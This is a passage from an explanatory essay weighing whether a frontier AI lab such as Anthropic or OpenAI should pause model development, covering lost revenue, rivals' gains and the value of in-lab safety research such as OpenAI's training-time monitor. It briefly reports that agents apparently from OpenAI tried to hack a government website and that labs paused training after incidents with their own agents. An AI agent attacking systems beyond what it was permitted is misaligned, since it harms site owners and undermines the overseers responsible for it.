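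Another objection is that revenue is only a means, and a much smaller lab could still do useful safety work. Outside groups already do some. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, a detail OpenAI had not confirmed at the time. Other work is hard to do from outside. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models during training uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and only a lab that trains such models can test it on them. A lab that had stopped could keep studying its last model, but the findings might apply less well to rivals' newer ones.

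### From lost revenue to a decision

Even if revenue would certainly fall, the argument against a lab stopping alone for two years doesn't rule out stopping for two months. That argument holds only if the stop lasts long enough to do serious damage. A delay of a few weeks doesn't do that, and a lab with Anthropic's savings could probably survive a halt of several months, though it might lose staff and investors' confidence.

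The loss also depends on rivals carrying on. They did so in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and Google released new models while OpenAI held one back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within a few months of each other, but each did so after incidents involving its own agents, so there is little sign that one lab's pause leads another to stop. A longer and more public halt might have more influence on governments, but nobody has tried one.

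If the projected lab's revenue halved in a year and all the lost business went to rivals with an 85% gross margin, those rivals would gain about $29 billion a year in gross profit, which they could spend on new models and other things. This supports Anthropic's worry about helping less careful developers, but the worry is weaker if most customers move to a lab with similar safeguards.

The hardest premise to defend is that the lab does more good by staying at the frontier than its next model does harm, and revenue figures can't establish whether that is true. A lab might reasonably continue if it expected its model to be only slightly risky and its research to make other labs safer. If it thought the model could cause a catastrophe, keeping its customers would be a poor reason to build it. Anthropic's policy allows for stopping in such a case even if rivals continue, since it says the company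 would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of its specific commitments applies.
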